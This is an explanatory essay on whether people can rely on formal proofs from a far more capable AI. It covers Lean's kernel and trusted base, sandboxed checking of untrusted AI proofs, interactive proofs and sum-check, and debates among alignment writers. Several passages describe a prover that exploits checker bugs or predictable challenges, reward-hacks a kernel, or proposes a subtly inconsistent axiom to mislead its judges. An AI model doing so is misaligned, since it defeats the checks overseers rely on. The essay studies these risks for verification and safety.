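# Whether humans can verify a formal proof written by a far more capable AI

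## What a formal proof is and what it takes to check one

A formal proof is a mathematical proof in a language so exact that a computer program can check every step. People have written such proofs since the late 1960s, slowly and mostly by hand. AI systems now write them too, sometimes for problems people had failed to solve. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* reports that in early 2026 a 23-year-old used ChatGPT and Lean, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, to solve Erdős Problem 1196. The problem had been open for 60 years, and solving it took just over 80 minutes of computing time.

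Suppose AI systems become far more capable than any mathematician and produce formal proofs that no person could have found or can follow. People might still be able to rely on these proofs, because a program can check the steps and the result does not depend on who wrote the proof. Whether this is enough depends on what the program checks and what it leaves for people to do.

### Journal proofs and formal proofs

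A proof in a mathematics journal is an argument written for people. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a textbook would write the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n*, observe that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), and stop. The argument is fine, but it leaves out what "even" means, why *m* + *n* is a whole number, and which law of arithmetic allows the regrouping. Readers supply all this without noticing. The gaps are wider in research papers, where "a standard argument shows" can stand for pages that the author expects any specialist to reconstruct. Referees check what they can, but no researcher can verify every result that new work needs. According to the Simons Foundation, mathematicians therefore tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust.

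A formal proof has no gaps for a reader to fill. Its author writes in a formal language with a fixed grammar and starts from axioms, which are sentences accepted without proof. Every later step must follow a rule of inference. The best-known rule allows anyone who has *P* and "*P* implies *Q*" to write down *Q*. The rule depends only on the form of the sentences, so it applies even if *P* has no meaning. Definitions introduce short names for longer expressions to keep the proof readable. In the textbook version, a formal proof is a finite list of sentences *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ, where each *s*ᵢ either is an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier sentences, and *s*ₙ is the statement, the sentence that the proof establishes.

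Checking a formal proof does not require a computer. The mathematician N. G. de Bruijn designed Automath, the first program for checking general mathematical proofs, in 1968. He called such checking "mechanical", and in *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance* he explained that he meant the word in its old sense, of a human being acting like a machine, doing pencil-and-paper work without having to think all the time about the meaning.

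### From what the user writes to what the kernel checks

Writing out every step by hand would be extremely tedious, so people use a proof assistant, software that lets them write something closer to ordinary mathematics and fills in the routine steps. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, is the most widely used. Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are older proof assistants. Lean's users share a library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib, and new proofs build on it as a paper builds on earlier papers.

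*Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, describes how Lean checks a proof. Lean first parses the user's text and expands its abbreviations. It then elaborates the text, which means working out whatever the user left implicit and translating the result into a much sparser core language. Users can also call tactics, which are commands such as "rewrite this using that equation"; each one runs a program that constructs a piece of the proof. These steps produce a proof term, a single complete expression in the core language. The kernel, a small separate program, accepts or rejects the proof term.

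Elaboration fills in much of what the user leaves out. *Quantifiers and Equality*, a chapter of a Lean textbook, has an example about an unspecified function *g* for which *g*(0, 0) = 0. To prove that some *x* satisfies *g*(*x*, *x*) = *x*, the user types `⟨0, hg⟩`, which gives 0 as the value of *x* and `hg` as the evidence. The full term runs to several lines. The same characters also prove that some *x* satisfies *g*(*x*, 0) = *x*, as well as two other statements, so the proof text alone does not determine which theorem it proves.

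In the core language, a statement is a type, in the programmer's sense of a label for the kind of thing an expression is, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. A proof of "*P* implies *Q*" is a function that turns any proof of *P* into a proof of *Q*. To check the expression *f p*, which applies such a function *f* to a proof *p* of *P*, the kernel looks up the type of *f*, *P* → *Q*, and the type of *p*, *P*. It confirms that the two occurrences of *P* match and assigns *f p* the type *Q*. This carries out the inference rule from above as a comparison of labels. Naskrecki, in *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, has students prove (*P* → *Q*) → *P* → *Q*. The whole proof term is λ*f p*. *f p*, the function that takes *f* and *p* and applies *f* to *p*. Similarly, a proof of "Every number has property *R*" is a function that takes any number *t* and returns a proof that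 *t* has *R*. Some comparisons require a calculation (the kernel accepts 2 + 3 = 5 by computing the sum). At the end, the kernel compares the type of the whole term with the statement. The term for a research theorem is vastly larger, but the kernel checks it with the same kinds of steps.

This arrangement follows the de Bruijn criterion, which allows a complicated program to find the proof as long as a simple one can check it. Adam Chlipala, quoted in ammkrn's *What is the kernel?*, concludes that anyone deciding whether to believe a proof can ignore possible bugs in the search and rely on the small kernel that checks the result. The Rocq and Lean manuals give the same reason for leaving tactics untrusted. If a tactic goes wrong, the kernel rejects the term it built.

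Paulson (2022) insists in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that Isabelle's design is an alternative to the de Bruijn criterion, not an implementation of it. Isabelle need not keep a proof object, because the programming language ensures that only the kernel's functions can create something of type "theorem". Both designs depend on the kernel being correct. Naskrecki writes in *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* that engineers cannot eliminate the need for trust, but they can concentrate it in code and rules small enough to inspect.

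The trusted base is everything that must still work as assumed when a proof is checked. For a Lean proof, ammkrn lists the logic itself, the kernel's implementation of that logic, and the hardware and operating system underneath. A user who does not export the proof to a separate program also trusts the parts of Lean outside the kernel, including the elaborator that translated the statement. An independent checker, written separately from the first, reduces the dependence on any one program, which matters because programmers have found faults in kernels, including Lean's. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a checker that can process all of Mathlib and runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official kernel. Writing a checker takes more than an afternoon, ammkrn estimates, but is within reach of a keen amateur.

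### The sum of two even numbers

Here is the earlier example in Lean, adapted from the version in Lean's textbook.

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_plus_even (x y : Nat) (hx : IsEven x) (hy : IsEven y) : IsEven (x + y) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hx
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hy
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The line that begins with `def` defines a natural number *n* as even if there exists (∃) a *k* with *n* = 2*k*. The line that begins with `theorem` contains the theorem's statement, which has two natural numbers, *x* and *y*, and two assumptions, that *x* is even (`hx`) and that *y* is even (`hy`). The conclusion, that *x* + *y* is even, comes after the second-to-last colon.

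Everything below that line is the proof, which closely follows the textbook argument. It gets a number *m* with *x* = 2*m* from `hx`, and a number *n* with *y* = 2*n* from `hy`. It then uses *m* + *n* as the number whose double is *x* + *y*, and justifies this with `rw`, a tactic that rewrites an equation using known equalities. `Nat.mul_add` is the library's name for the law that multiplication distributes over addition, which the textbook left out.

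To rely on this theorem, a reader must understand the definition and the statement, including what `Nat` and `+` mean. The remaining lines only need to pass the kernel's check. The textbook also gives a longer proof of the same statement. Replacing this proof with the longer one, or with ten thousand lines of unreadable machine-generated proof that the kernel accepts, would not change what the theorem establishes.

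The reader has to check that the definition of `IsEven` matches its name, because the kernel does not. If the definition read `∃ k, n = k`, every number would count as "even", and the kernel would still accept a suitable proof of the theorem. Even correct definitions take some reading. Mathlib defines *n* as even when *n* = *r* + *r* for some *r*, according to a tutorial from ZIB (2024). For natural numbers this is equivalent to *n* = 2*r*, but the reader has to see that it is. In a research-level statement, where one definition rests on dozens of others, people do get this wrong.

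### Unfinished proofs and added axioms

Lean lets a user state a theorem and leave the proof for later.

```lean
theorem even_plus_even (x y : Nat) (hx : IsEven x) (hy : IsEven y) : IsEven (x + y) := sorry
```

In Lean, the word `sorry` can stand in for a missing part of a proof, and Lean warns that the declaration uses it. `sorry` relies on an axiom, `sorryAx`, that can prove any statement. This is useful for planning a long proof from the top down. It can also mislead people, because a later theorem can use the unfinished one, and Lean's editor will then show the later theorem with its usual mark of success.

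A user can also add axioms openly. Lean's *Axioms*, another chapter of the manual, gives the bluntest possible case.

```lean
axiom false_is_true : False
theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := false_is_true.elim
```

The kernel correctly accepts the second line, because anything follows from a false assumption, including 2 = 5. Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent, but it can report them. The command `#print axioms two_eq_five` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The list includes `false_is_true`, and for a theorem that relies on an unfinished proof it would include `sorryAx`.

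Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection. `Quot.sound` makes two related objects equal when a mathematician has chosen to treat related objects as the same. Any other axiom a proof uses needs an explanation. Some axioms show that the proof relied on compiled code for a calculation, in which case the reader must also trust Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel.

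The Lean manual recommends a tool called comparator for checking proofs from a source that might be trying to deceive, a category in which Lean's developers include unreviewed AI-generated proofs. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file and lists the permitted axioms. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, where the prover's code can do no harm, and exports the proof term. Outside the sandbox, it replays the term through the kernel and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file. It can also run a second kernel, nanoda, according to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index. Lean's developers say that users must still trust, among other things, that the trusted file contains no mistakes.

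### Why checking is easier than finding

A formal proof is finite, so checking it is a finite task. A checker compares each step with the rules and stops at the end or at the first fault. No step requires insight. Lean complicates this slightly because a step may include a calculation, and its developers concede that a specially crafted term can keep the type checker running forever. They know of only deliberately constructed cases. This doesn't let false proofs through, because the checker must finish before it can accept a proof.

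Finding a proof is harder than checking one. A search can find a proof of any provable statement by running the checker on every possible string of symbols, in order of length, until one passes. This is too slow to be practical. More seriously, if the statement has no proof, the search runs forever, and someone watching it can't tell whether to keep waiting or give up.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can always determine, correctly and in finite time, whether a statement has a proof. Suppose such a procedure existed. Take any computer program and form the statement "this program eventually halts". If the program halts, a step-by-step record of its run can serve as a proof. If it does not, the statement is false and has no proof, assuming that the axioms do not prove falsehoods of this kind. The procedure could therefore be used to determine whether any program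 halts, which Turing had proved impossible.

No general method can compute, for every provable statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, a computer could decide whether any given statement is provable by searching every proof up to that limit, and no algorithm can decide this for all statements. Some short statements therefore have only enormous proofs, and checking one may take longer than any computer could run, even though the check is finite.

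A statement can be easy to write formally even when no proof of it is known. One beginner's exercise in Lean's textbook is to write the formal statement of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has published an accepted proof of it. Greater capability helps a prover search for a proof but doesn't change the rules that the finished proof must satisfy.

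### Four things that "verify the proof" can mean

Verifying a proof can mean checking that its steps are valid, so that the statement follows from the axioms by the rules. The kernel does this check. Its acceptance of the proof, together with the list of axioms used, is evidence that the steps are valid, to the extent that the trusted base is reliable.

They may mean that the statement is faithful, the usual term for a statement that means what the people relying on it take it to mean. Lean's developers warn users to keep this question separate from whether the theorem has a valid proof. The kernel cannot determine whether a statement is faithful, because it has access only to the formal sentence, which does not record what people intended.

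A proof about a program, a chip or a network protocol is always about a mathematical description of it, though people may take the proof to mean that the statement holds of the real system. For example, it is a theorem that *a* + *b* is never smaller than *a* for Lean's natural numbers, but this is false of a 64-bit register, where a sum that is too large wraps round to a small number. ammkrn similarly distinguishes a proof about a program, for which the kernel is enough, from a claim about how the compiled program behaves, which also depends on the compiler.

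Or they may mean that a person understands why the statement is true. Someone who read only the definition and the statement of `even_plus_even` and saw that the kernel had accepted the proof would know that the theorem holds but might have no idea why. The kernel's acceptance also doesn't distinguish deep theorems from dull ones. Lean will certify that 17 + 18 = 35, as the mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarked to the Simons Foundation.

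Much of the disagreement over proofs from a far more capable AI arises because people mean different things by "verify". Those who say a simple program can verify any prover's work mean that it can check the steps, and they usually add that people must have understood the statement. Others reply that a verifier's mind would have to match the prover's. They may be thinking of understanding what the statement means, whether it accurately describes a machine, or why it is true, and they could still agree that a program can check the steps. Some disagreement would remain even if everyone used the word in the same way, because some people doubt that the checker itself would be reliable against a prover clever enough to look for its faults.

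## What complexity theory shows about weak checkers and strong provers

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how much a limited checker can rely on a prover with no limits. The prover in their theorems can finish any calculation instantly, knows the checker's program, and lies whenever that would help convince the checker. No AI will be that capable, so a guarantee that holds against this prover holds against any AI. The theorems assume that the checker runs exactly as its designers specified.

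### Claims with short proofs

NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the proof's length and the checking time grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Computer scientists call this polynomial growth. The number of cases in a blind search usually grows much faster, like 2ⁿ.

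*Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) describes NP with two characters, an infinitely powerful prover named Pat and an ordinary checker named Vanna. Pat claims that the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points have the same colour. Finding such a colouring may take an enormous search, but to prove the claim Pat only has to send the colouring, and Vanna checks each link in turn. If no valid colouring exists, every colouring Pat could send has a link with the same colour at both ends, and Vanna will find it no matter how powerful Pat is.

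Formal proofs fit the same pattern. A prover can establish the claim "This statement has a proof of at most a million symbols" by sending the proof, and the kernel plays Vanna's part. This sets aside the long calculations that Lean allows inside a single step.

The opposite claim, that no valid colouring exists, is harder to prove. Pat could go through every colouring and point out the fault in each, but a network of 100 points has 3¹⁰⁰ colourings, about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Nobody has found a form of short proof that works for every such network, and most researchers think there is none.

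### Asking random questions

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, proposed a different kind of proof. Their checker, which the literature calls the verifier, can question the prover over several rounds and can choose its questions at random. In exchange it accepts a small chance of error. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, gives the two conditions that such an interactive proof must meet:

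- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the checker with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can convince the checker with probability greater than 1/3.

Soundness covers every possible prover strategy, including those the protocol's designers never thought of. The exact fractions don't matter much, because the checker can repeat the protocol with fresh random questions. In many protocols an honest prover with a true claim always succeeds, so the checker can reject after a single failure. After 20 repetitions, the checker accepts a false claim with probability at most (1/3)²⁰, which is less than one in three billion.

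In a 1987 example from Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, a checker can catch a false claim even from a prover with unlimited computing power. The prover claims that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from their labels, the shuffled copy contains no information about which one the checker picked, so the prover can only guess. Its chance of guessing right ten times in a row is less than one in a thousand.

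Lund and colleagues recall that most theorists expected interactive proofs to add little to NP. Two results changed this in December 1989, according to the timeline in *Lecture Notes 22*, a university course handout. On 13 December, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed that interactive proofs can establish how many solutions a problem in NP has, including that it has none. On 26 December, Adi Shamir extended their method to the result he published as *IP = PSPACE* (1992).

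IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time checker. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. Shamir proved that the two classes are equal, so a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a checker of the answer even when the checker has far too little time to analyse the game.

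The theorem also shows that no problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof. A computer with polynomial memory can go through all possible conversations between checker and prover, one at a time, and calculate the best chance any prover has of convincing the checker. It can therefore solve every problem that has an interactive proof.

### The sum-check protocol with numbers

These results rely on a method now called the sum-check protocol, which lets a checker confirm the sum of an enormous number of terms without adding them up.

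The following example is small enough to check by hand. Let *g*(*x*, *y*) = *xy* + *x* + 1, with all arithmetic done modulo 97, keeping only the remainder after division by 97. The prover claims that the values of *g* add up to 7 when *x* and *y* each run over 0 and 1. This is true, since the four values are 1, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose the checker has too little computing power to add four numbers.

1. The prover adds the two cases for *y* and leaves *x* open as *X*. This gives *g*(*X*, 0) + *g*(*X*, 1) = (*X* + 1) + (2*X* + 1) = 3*X* + 2, and the prover sends 3*X* + 2.
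2. The checker puts in *X* = 0 and *X* = 1 and gets 2 + 5 = 7, which agrees with the claim. It does not yet know whether 3*X* + 2 is the right expression.
3. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 10, and calculates 3 × 10 + 2 = 32. The prover must now show that *g*(10, 0) + *g*(10, 1) = 32.
4. The prover sends *g*(10, *Y*) = 10*Y* + 11. The checker puts in 0 and 1 and gets 11 + 21 = 32, as required.
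5. The checker picks another random number, say 5, and calculates 10 × 5 + 11 = 61. It then works out *g*(10, 5) from the original formula, gets 50 + 10 + 1 = 61, and accepts.

The checker evaluated *g* only once, at a point that was not even among the original four.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 8. It can't send 3*X* + 2, because the values of that line at 0 and 1 add up to 7. It needs another straight line, such as 4*X* + 2, whose values there are 2 and 6. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, even modulo 97, and these two meet only at *X* = 0. If the checker happens to pick 0, the prover can answer honestly from then on, and the checker will accept the false claim.

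If the checker picks 10, the prover must defend a sum of 42 when the true sum is 32. It might send the line 20*Y* + 11, whose values at *Y* = 0 and *Y* = 1 are 11 and 31, which add up to 42. This line agrees with the correct one, 10*Y* + 11, only at *Y* = 0. When the checker picks 5, the false line gives 111, or 14 modulo 97. The checker calculates *g*(10, 5) = 61 and rejects.

In each of the two rounds, at most one of the 97 numbers the checker might pick lets a false claim through, so a false claim survives with probability at most 2/97, or about 2 per cent. A more capable prover can't beat this limit, because two different lines cross at most once, and the prover has to choose where the false line crosses the true one before the checker picks a number.

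The argument works only if the prover can't predict the checker's choices. A prover that knew the first number would be 10 could send 54*X* + 74. Modulo 97, this line's values at 0 and 1 add up to 8, as the false claim requires, and its value at 10 is the correct 32. The checker must also reject any message that is not a straight line, since a more complicated curve could match the right line at almost every point. Finally, the checker must calculate one value of *g* itself. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, includes an example of cheating modulo 7 that passes every intermediate check and fails only this last one.

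MIT's notes prove more generally that if the polynomial has *m* variables, none with an exponent above *d*, and the arithmetic is modulo a prime *p*, a false claim survives with probability at most *md*/*p*. As in the example, the proof relies on the fact that two different polynomials of degree *d* in one variable agree on at most *d* numbers. *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025) tightens the bound by tracking the chance that a false claim escapes detection from round to round. In *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024) formally proved the protocol sound in Isabelle. Their version uses the total degree, which is 2 for *g* because of the term *xy*, so it gives the weaker bound of 4/97. They point out that using the degree in each variable separately gives the tighter bound.

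With 100 variables, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, about 10³⁰, but the checker exchanges only 100 short messages with the prover. If every exponent is at most 1 and the prime has 128 binary digits, the chance of accepting a false sum is below one in 10³⁶.

The protocol can also settle Pat's harder claim, that a network has no valid three-colouring. Each link is given an expression that equals 1 if the colours at its ends differ and 0 if they match. The product of these expressions is 1 for a valid colouring and 0 for any other, so its sum over all colourings is the number of valid ones. Pat claims that this sum is 0, and Vanna runs the protocol with a prime larger than the number of colourings, so that no other count can be mistaken for 0. For the network of 100 points, she needs 100 rounds instead of having to examine 5 × 10⁴⁷ colourings herself. Lund and colleagues worked with a different sum,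 the permanent of a matrix, and other researchers soon found this more direct translation from logic to arithmetic.

### Reading a few symbols of a long proof

Babai, Fortnow and colleagues showed in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (1991) that anyone who has a formal proof can rewrite it, in polynomial time, so that a checker needs to read only a tiny, random part of it. A kernel, by contrast, reads every step. The checker's running time grows as a fixed power of the logarithm of the proof's length. Logarithms grow very slowly, and Babai and colleagues note that the logarithm of the number of particles in the visible universe is under 300.

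The PCP theorem, named for "probabilistically checkable proofs" and proved in the early 1990s, shows that the checker needs to read only a fixed number of symbols, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes. If the statement has no proof within the length allowed, anything the prover writes fails at least half the time, and the checker can repeat the test until the chance of error is negligible.

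This seems impossible at first, because an ordinary proof with one bad step looks fine everywhere else. The rewriting spreads any difference over the whole text. Thaler has a small example modulo 11. The lists (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0) differ in one place. For each list, take the polynomial of degree at most 2 that has those values at 0, 1 and 2, and write down its values at all eleven numbers:

2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 7, 0, 5, 0, 7, 4

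2, 1, 0, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3

The longer lists differ in nine places out of eleven, so comparing them at one random position would probably reveal a difference. The full construction also has to test whether the text is an encoding of this kind and whether the encoded proof follows the rules.

Babai and colleagues imagined one reliable PC monitoring many supercomputers that run powerful but unreliable software. For this to work, the prover must fix the whole proof before the checker decides where to look, because a program that produced entries on demand could adapt them to earlier questions. One remedy is to run a second copy of the program separately and put some of the same questions to it. The statement must also be encoded. Otherwise, a spot check could miss a small change to the statement, and the checker would accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem.

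### Soundness that depends on the prover's limits

Many proof systems in practical use are sound only against provers with bounded computing power. Thaler calls these systems "arguments" and reserves the word "proof" for systems that are sound against any prover. In an argument system, false claims may have "proofs" that the checker would accept, but finding one should take an infeasible amount of computation.

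A checker can spot-check a long proof without storing it if the prover first sends a short fingerprint of the proof, computed with a cryptographic hash function. The checker then requests individual entries, and the prover reveals them with evidence that they match the fingerprint. There are more possible proofs than fingerprints, so some proofs must share one. A prover that found a suitable pair could change its answers after seeing which entries the checker requested. The system is secure only if finding such a pair is too hard for the prover.

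Another common technique, the Fiat–Shamir transformation, removes the conversation. The prover calculates the checker's "random" number by applying a hash function to its own message, and publishes a single document that anyone can check. This would be unsafe in the example modulo 97, because there are 96 lines that support the false sum of 8, pass the first check and cross the true line somewhere. The prover can calculate the hash for each line and look for one where the result matches the crossing point. If the hash values behave like random numbers, it has about a 63 per cent chance of finding one, and if it fails it can search again in the second round. With a 128-bit prime, the same search would take about 10³⁸ attempts.

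Even at that size, the guarantee has gaps. According to *Finding a Nash Equilibrium Is No Easier Than Breaking Fiat-Shamir*, a central open question in cryptography is how to construct hash functions that make the Fiat-Shamir transformation sound, even though the transformation has been used successfully for more than three decades. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues list several failures in published proof systems. One description of the transformation left certain values out of the hash, which made several implementations vulnerable. A proof system used by the cryptocurrency Zcash was insecure because it published extra setup information.

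The distinction matters when the prover is far more capable than people. Cryptographers believe certain problems are hard, largely because many able people have failed to find a fast way to solve them. A much better mathematician might find one. The bound of 2/97 doesn't depend on any such belief, and neither does Vanna's inspection of a colouring. Checking an ordinary formal proof doesn't either, because an ideal kernel only applies fixed rules to the whole proof.

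### Whether the checker needs a matching mind

These results show that a verifier does not always have to be as capable as the prover. When a precisely stated claim has a short proof, Vanna can verify it by inspecting the links. Interactive proofs also allow a weaker verifier to check some claims for which nobody knows a short conventional proof.

Soundness holds for a real AI as fully as for the ideal prover, because the ideal prover could use any strategy that the AI could. But completeness guarantees only that some prover can convince the checker of a true claim, and a particular AI may not be powerful enough. For example, the honest prover in the larger sum-check example might have to add 2¹⁰⁰ terms one by one, which no existing machine can do. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed interactive proofs in which the honest prover needs only polynomial time and the checker needs far less,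 but these are for problems that a computer could already solve in polynomial time. An AI might also be right about something it cannot prove, and the checker would then have no basis for accepting the claim.

The theorems also apply only to formally stated claims. Babai and colleagues note that a complete formal statement must include the definitions, basic concepts and assumptions of its field, as well as the axioms and rules of logic. They expected the result to be "very large and ugly", though manageable for a computer. Nobody has an agreed formal statement of "this AI is safe". The theorems also don't provide a method for settling every question, such as whether an arbitrary program halts, which sceptics of verification often raise.

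### True statements without usable proofs

Some true statements cannot be proved from the accepted axioms, however capable the prover. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that this holds for any set of axioms that an algorithm can list, that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, and that is consistent, meaning it does not lead to a contradiction.

Other statements have only enormous proofs. One example is "This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols." Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If the sentence had a proof that short, Peano arithmetic could also prove that the short proof exists, which would contradict the sentence. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentence has no short proof and is therefore true. It does have a very long proof, which checks every string of fewer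 than a googolplex symbols and finds that none of them proves the sentence.

The argument in the last paragraph took only a few lines, but it assumed that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. Adding its consistency as a new axiom turns those few lines into a short formal proof. Gödel's 1936 speed-up theorem generalises the example. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, adding an axiom of this kind gives some theorems a proof of length n when their shortest proof without it is longer than f(n).

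Harvey Friedman found a more natural example, a statement about finite trees (the branching diagrams of graph theory). Its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic is longer than a tower of exponents 2^(2^(2^…)) with a thousand 2s, but it has a short proof in a stronger system that can also reason about sets of numbers. Spot-checking would not help with the long proof, because even the logarithm of that tower is a tower with 999 2s, and somebody would still have to write the proof.

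Lean's axioms are much stronger than Peano arithmetic, so Lean can handle both of these examples. But the speed-up theorem applies to Lean's axioms too. Some statements have only impossibly long proofs in Lean but would have short ones if another axiom were added. A far more capable prover could therefore offer people a short proof that they could rely on only if they accepted a new axiom.

As with `false_is_true`, a checker can list the new axiom in its report but cannot determine whether it is true. The old axioms also cannot guarantee that a new one is safe if the new one implies that the old ones are consistent. If the old axioms could prove that adding the new one preserves their consistency, the enlarged system would prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed no consistent system of this kind can do.

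Mathematicians judge new axioms on other grounds, such as whether they seem true of the objects they describe, what follows from them, and how long people have used them without finding a contradiction. A difference in ability does matter here, because a prover that understood an axiom's consequences far better than its judges could propose one that looked harmless but led to a contradiction they would take centuries to find. People can protect themselves by rejecting the axiom and accepting only a weaker theorem, "if the new axiom is true, then so is this statement", which the kernel can check from the axioms they already accept.

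## The view that checking gets harder as the prover gets more capable

A writer on LessWrong, an internet forum about AI and rationality, had expected that no intelligence could easily verify the workings of another one level above it. The writer was discussing whether an AI could build a more capable successor. People had to invent science and develop computers before they could prove some modern theorems, the writer reasoned, so a superhuman AI would presumably need inventions on a similar scale before it could check a successor that solved problems it couldn't solve itself.

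The doubter was responding to a narrower claim than they had realised. Another participant had said that it is almost trivial to check a *proof* that a program is correct, not to check the program itself. The doubter then asked whether someone would have to verify the checking too, and where this would end. The reply was that designers of proof assistants such as Coq keep the checker small, in the hope that people can understand it and prove it correct without a machine's help.

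This is a good answer for formal proofs, because the kernel checks the proof itself, regardless of the mind that produced it. Vanna doesn't have to know how Pat found a colouring. The answer is less useful for finding out whether the successor AI would behave well, since nobody has a formal statement of that to prove. It also assumes that the small checker has no serious faults, which matters more if the prover is looking for them.

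### A strong search against a weak judge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that a capable enough system will defeat any judge with exploitable flaws. He imagines an AI that writes English sentences and a person who rates each one from 1 to 100 for how good and useful it seems. Even if training works perfectly and the AI wants only a high rating for its next sentence, he expects this to go wrong. Human brains evolved among human persuaders, so people can judge arguments well enough to cope with each other. He sees no reason why that ability should hold up against a far more powerful search for sentences that people rate highly.

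Some simple statistics lie behind this. Let *V* be the true value of a sentence and *D* the error in its rating, so that the rating is *U* = *V* + *D*. Anyone who picks the sentences with the highest *U* favours large errors as well as high value. If *V* and *D* are independent and follow bell curves centred on 0, the average true value of the sentences rated *u* is

*u* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*D*)),

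where var is the variance, a measure of spread. With equal variances, sentences rated 3 have an average true value of 1.5. If the errors have ten times the variance of the true values, sentences rated 11 have an average true value of only 1. They are still better than the overall average of 0, but most of the rating is error. Real ratings can behave much worse than bell curves. For some rare kinds of sentence the error may be enormous, and a wider search is more likely to reach them.

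Yudkowsky illustrates this with early web search. Pages that contained the word "omelette" usually had something to do with omelettes, so an engine that counted the word worked well. Then spammers filled their sales pages with the word, and the correlation broke for pages written to exploit it. In a stranger case from computer security, the Rowhammer attack, a program writes to one part of memory over and over until a bit in a neighbouring part flips. An engineer who didn't know about this quirk of the chips could read the attacker's code and not see why it would work.

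If a kernel replaces the person, its "rating" is accept or reject, and the true value is whether the proof is valid. A correct kernel makes no errors, so even the most powerful search for proofs it accepts will find only valid ones. Yudkowsky's argument applies to judges with errors to exploit. It gives no reason to think that every judge has them, though it is a good reason not to assume that a judge has none just because nobody has found any. Someone in the same discussion wouldn't expect an AI to break people's judgement if it could output only single steps of a mathematical proof and people rated each step without seeing the others. A proof can become far more complicated overall while its individual steps stay as simple as before.

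The argument also depends on what the AI is trying to do. The blogger turntrout reserves the term "grader optimization" for cases where the grader's output is the main or only thing the actor optimises. Someone whose only goal in life is to find the plan they would rate as the most fun is doing this, but someone who just picks the plan for the day that sounds the most fun is not. A prover that developers reward whenever a kernel accepts its output is at risk of becoming this kind of optimiser, because the training strengthens whatever gets proofs accepted, whether that is writing valid proofs or exploiting a bug.

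Even people who share Yudkowsky's general worry tend to make an exception for formal proofs. The LessWrong page *relevant limited ai* describes an AI that may only output formal proofs of theorems it is given. A simple checker in a sandbox, whose exact code the AI doesn't know, outputs 1 or 0 and then discards the proof. According to the page, if nobody can hack the checker, people gain "trustworthy knowledge that a theorem is provable". But the page argues that this knowledge wouldn't be useful enough, because nobody has a plan for averting catastrophe that needs only a superhuman ability to find out which theorems are provable. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* extends the arrangement to every problem in NP, but cautions that without a "yes" from the checker, people can't tell whether the answer is no or the AI failed.

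Discarding the proof protects people from anything in it that might mislead or manipulate them. They also lose any chance of learning from it.

### Programs that halt

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that checking an answer is not always easier than producing it. For example, it is trivial to write a program that halts, but Turing proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. People who want to delegate work to AI often say that checking is easier, an intuition Wentworth attributes to problems in NP, which are by definition the problems whose answers are easy to check.

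Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the example is less troubling than it looks. If a customer asks for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall, the easy way to satisfy them is to build a 12-inch pile. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to verify, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a customer who asks for a program that halts can say "try again" if they receive one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic.

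Wentworth thought this missed the main danger. A verifier has to work for every possible input, and an adversary will look for one that seems fine but isn't, so the customer won't know to send it back. He also thought everyday experience is misleading because people mostly delegate work that is easy to check. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. He suggested that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers under that threat either, and that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough to delegate work to AI.

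That standard suits mathematics less well than it suits many other kinds of work. Later proofs use earlier theorems, and anything can be proved from a false one, so a library in which one theorem in a hundred was false would be worthless as a foundation.

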